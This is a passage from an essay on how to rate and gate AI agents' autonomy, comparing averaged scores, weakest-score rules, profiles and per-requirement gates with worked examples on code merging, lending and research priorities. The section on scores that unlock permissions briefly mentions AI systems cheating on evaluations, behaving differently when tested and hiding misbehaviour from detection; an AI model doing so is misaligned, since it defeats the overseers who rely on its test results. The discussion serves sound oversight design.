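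*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) keeps a weighted score but caps it if the agent has a blocking failure, however well the agent does on everything else. Its example is a lending agent that uses personal data to assess creditworthiness and takes consequential actions without human oversight. The test report shows the score before the cap (the "gauge") and after it (the "gate"), and people base the release decision on the gate. With invented numbers, an agent might have a gauge of 88 and a gate of 40. Its developer can still see progress in the gauge, but more capability won't get the agent released. This answers the objection, although the cap matters much more than the average for any agent with a blocking failure.

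### A different bar for each decision

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, sets a separate autonomy tier for each type of task. The tier depends on how well-defined the task is, how easily people can check the result, how much harm an error would do and how good the AI system's record is on that type of task. On well-defined work that is easy to check, a system with the best record gets tier 4 if errors do little harm, but only tier 2 if they could cause serious legal, financial or safety problems. A system that has never done a type of task starts as "unproven" on it, whatever its general capabilities.

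A single scale could allow for this with different pass marks. The company might require a score of 60 for merging documentation and 90 for merging changes to the login system. AI scores lack equal intervals, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, but pass marks wouldn't need them because they depend only on the order of the scores.

Pass marks work if every system that is ready for a harder decision is also ready for the easier ones. That is plausible for documentation and login code, but much less so for code and loans. One agent may review code well and assess borrowers badly, while another does the reverse. If both score 75, they will pass or fail together wherever the pass marks are set, so at least one will be given a job it can't do or denied one it can.

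*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a composite index of autonomy, though it calls such indices "useful but coarse". It adds a "delegability frontier", a curve that shows how much work people can delegate at each standard of quality. For example, an agent might be able to take over 60% of a company's tasks if 80% of the results have to be acceptable, but only 10% of the tasks if 99% do. The curve is more informative than a single number, but the paper also summarizes it by the area under it. Two agents with the same area can differ greatly at the 99% standard, which is the one that matters for a risky decision.

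### Better agents, less attentive people

In the first section's example, a better model led to ten times as much damage because the company let it merge more changes than its engineers could check. Improvement can lower readiness even when the amount of work stays the same. The National Academies describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results under normal conditions but makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to notice a problem and take over.

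Kaber sees the same danger in partly automated cars. Drivers let the car handle small corrections, so they get less practice, but they still have to take over suddenly in some of the hardest situations. The risk grows if drivers' skill at handling moderate hazards declines faster than engineers can automate the response to them.

Invented numbers show how this could affect a readiness scale:

| Decisions with a serious error | Errors people catch in time | Damaging errors per 1,000 decisions |
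|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 |

The agent improves with each row, but the middle row is the most dangerous because errors are rare enough that people stop paying close attention but still common enough to do harm. A scale that tracked only the agent's reliability would rise throughout and would not show this danger.

The scale could instead measure damaging errors directly. This would put the three rows in the right order, but only after the damage had happened. The company could also prevent the dip by having engineers review some changes without the agent's help. The National Academies cite evidence that alternating manual and automated work keeps people more engaged and helps them retain their skills. If the company has 200 changes a week and engineers review one day's 40 changes this way, at ten minutes each, that would take almost seven hours a week.

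The size of the dip is uncertain because most of the experiments tested students on simple simulated tasks, so Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism applies here too. The radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions are better evidence that professionals can be affected, but nobody has measured the effect for engineers who supervise current agents.

### Scores that unlock permissions

Once a score determines what an agent may do, developers have a reason to raise it in the fastest way. Suppose ten points of coding ability take a month of work and ten points of trustworthiness take six months. If both have the same weight, a month spent on coding raises the score six times as much as a month spent on trustworthiness. Developers also have a reason to argue for favourable scoring rules. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on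 how METR treated cheating, a difference that could easily move a system up several levels.

AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested. Chan and colleagues point out that if systems try to hide misbehaviour, it could be hard to tell whether safety is improving. In that case, training a system until it scores high on trustworthiness might partly teach it to avoid detection.

Separate scores wouldn't remove these incentives, since developers can train for each score. A better response is to make permissions easy to lose. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for managing teams of coding agents, an agent earns a level for one class of tasks at a time. There are four levels above simple suggestions. At the second, the agent may edit code and hand it back without approval at each step, provided that its claims about the work are verified or clearly flagged. At the highest, it may merge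 and deploy code within a policy that people set. This requires a signed record of where each piece of software came from and a log that people can replay. An agent automatically drops to a lower level if its results in repeated tests or real use get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

Automatic demotion reduces the incentive to train agents for the test, because an agent that passes and then performs badly will soon lose its permissions. But it works only if people or software notice the failures. It also comes too late if the first serious failure can't be undone, so it is much better suited to code that engineers can roll back than to irreversible decisions.

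### Who may decide

Suppose two companies test the same lending agent and get identical scores. One has permission to lend and a manager who accepts responsibility for the agent's mistakes, while the other has neither. The scores don't reflect this difference, but only the first company could justifiably let the agent approve loans.

*AI-GRACE* (2026) lists three conditions for using an agent. Evidence must show that the technology can do the job, the law, contracts and company policy must permit the use, and someone accountable must accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition doesn't mean the others are met. Consent from the people affected by the agent's decisions is separate from all three. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly uses one scale for an agent's capability and another for the autonomy it is allowed. The capability level informs the autonomy level but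 doesn't determine it.

The older dispute over levels included this objection too. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that only people decide how to delegate authority and only people bear responsibility for the consequences. EE World lists the failure to identify who is responsible for outcomes among the criticisms Kaber discussed in 2018. This argument needs the least change of all the old ones to apply to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on what the machine can do.

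Supporters of a single scale can reply that a legislature or regulator could set the pass mark, so that a system that reached it would have permission as well as evidence in its favour. Many safety standards work this way, which is a good reason to want measurements that officials can use. But the permission would come from the body that set the mark. If lawmakers raised the mark from 80 to 90, a system that scored 85 would lose its permission without having become any worse.

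### Profiles, weakest scores and gates

As one alternative to a single average, a company can publish a profile that reports capability, trustworthiness, oversight and other dimensions side by side. A profile shows combinations that an average would hide. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in the AI's research output. Either trend might be harmless alone, but together they could be a serious concern.

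The drawback of a profile of separate scores is that it doesn't determine what to do. Two managers can reach opposite decisions from the same scores, and a manager facing a deadline can find a reason to disregard the lowest score.

Another option is to use the lowest score as the overall score, so that an agent with scores of 95, 90 and 40 counts as a 40. High capability then can't hide poor oversight. But even this can be too generous, because parts that work separately may fail together. NASA, which rates how ready technologies are for space, warns that a system's readiness level depends on how its parts are integrated as well as on the least ready part. In its training example, a pointing system had already worked for 90 days on a small satellite. That flight is only partial evidence that the system is ready for the new mission, which adds a reaction wheel, needs more precise pointing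 and lasts longer, exposing the equipment to more radiation. Similarly, an agent and a code-testing tool may both have good records and still fail when the company connects them.

In other cases, rating an agent by its weakest score is too strict. Suppose an agent's true level is 80 on five tests, and chance moves each result by about 3 points. The lowest result will average about 76.5. With ten tests it will average about 75.4, so the agent looks worse only because the company tested it more. The rule also needs all the scores to be comparable, and it is unclear in what sense an 80 for accuracy equals an 80 for oversight.

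With gates, the company sets a separate minimum for each requirement and the agent must meet all of them, so the scores don't need to be comparable. Different decisions can have different gates, and a requirement that doesn't matter for a decision can have none.

Gates can also give wrong results by chance. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent gates, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Retesting can cause the opposite error. An agent that should fail but has a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The company should therefore limit retests or combine the results of all attempts. It also has to decide in advance what to do when the uncertainty range around a score includes the minimum, a problem Anthropic ran into with its threshold for doubling the pace of progress.

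### One system, three decisions

Suppose the company's AI system could merge tested code, approve loans for a lending business and set priorities for a research team. The company measures how often careful human review confirms its decisions (accuracy), how often it decides the same way when the same case comes up again (consistency), how often an auditor can confirm the reasons it gives (explanations) and how often people catch its errors before they do damage (oversight). All the numbers are invented:

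| | Merging tested code | Approving loans | Setting research priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 (gate: 95) | 98 (gate: 97) | unknown (gate: 80) |
| Consistency | 92 (gate: 85) | 91 (gate: 90) | 88 (gate: 85) |
| Explanations | 50 (no gate) | 55 (gate: 90) | 85 (gate: 80) |
| Oversight | 90 (gate: 85) | 80 (gate: 80) | unknown (gate: 80) |
| Average of known scores | 82 | 81 | 86.5 |
| Lowest known score | 50 | 55 | 85 |

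The rules lead to very different handovers:

| Rule | Merging tested code | Approving loans | Setting research priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 80 | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |
| Lowest score of at least 70 | Keep with people | Keep with people | Hand over |
| Lowest score of at least 70, with unknown scores as zero | Keep with people | Keep with people | Keep with people |
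| All gates | Hand over | Keep with people | Keep with people |

Research priorities get the highest average because their scores for the two hardest things to measure are missing. The lowest-score rule has the same flaw: under it, the company would hand over only the decision it knows least about. Counting unknown scores as zero fixes both rules and lowers the average for research priorities to about 43. Anyone who builds a readiness scale therefore has to decide how to treat missing evidence, and that choice can matter more than the weights.

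The weakest-score rule would keep people in charge of merging code because the system often gives poor reasons for its decisions, even though the code has already passed its tests and engineers can undo a merge. People would have to do 200 reviews a week at ten minutes each, or about 33 hours of work. If the company hands the decision over, the system will get about eight decisions a week wrong, and people will catch all but roughly one of them in time. The gates allow the handover because the company decided beforehand that explanations weren't essential here. A manager who saw only the profile might well reach the same conclusion, but another manager might not.

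Approving loans and merging code have almost the same average score, but a refused loan applicant needs a reason they can check or contest. Suppose the business gets 1,000 applications a month and refuses 300. If the system explains refusals as poorly as it explains its other decisions, about 135 of the 300 will get reasons that an auditor can't confirm. About 20 decisions a month will be wrong, and four of those will not be reversed. The accuracy score may also be too high, because the business never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

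Keeping all the loan decisions with staff also has drawbacks. At half an hour per application, it takes 500 hours a month, and applicants wait longer. The business could let the system approve loans but send every case it would refuse to a person, which would cut staff time to 150 hours a month. It would then need a separate gate for wrong approvals, since these can leave borrowers with debts they can't afford.

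Setting research priorities fails the gates because nobody knows how often the system is right or whether people would notice a bad choice in time. If a committee spends two weeks every quarter choosing projects while the agents sit idle, keeping the decision with people loses up to eight weeks of the agents' work a year. A bad priority that goes unnoticed for a year could set research back much more than that, but so could the committee's failure to recognize a promising project.

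A gate that no system can pass is in effect a ban, so the company should look for ways to get the missing scores. It could ask the system to rank old proposals whose results came out after its training ended, and slip in some known to have failed. It could also let the system choose a tenth of the projects while the committee chooses the rest. If each project takes a year, even a rough comparison between the two groups would take several years, and by then the company would probably be using a different model.
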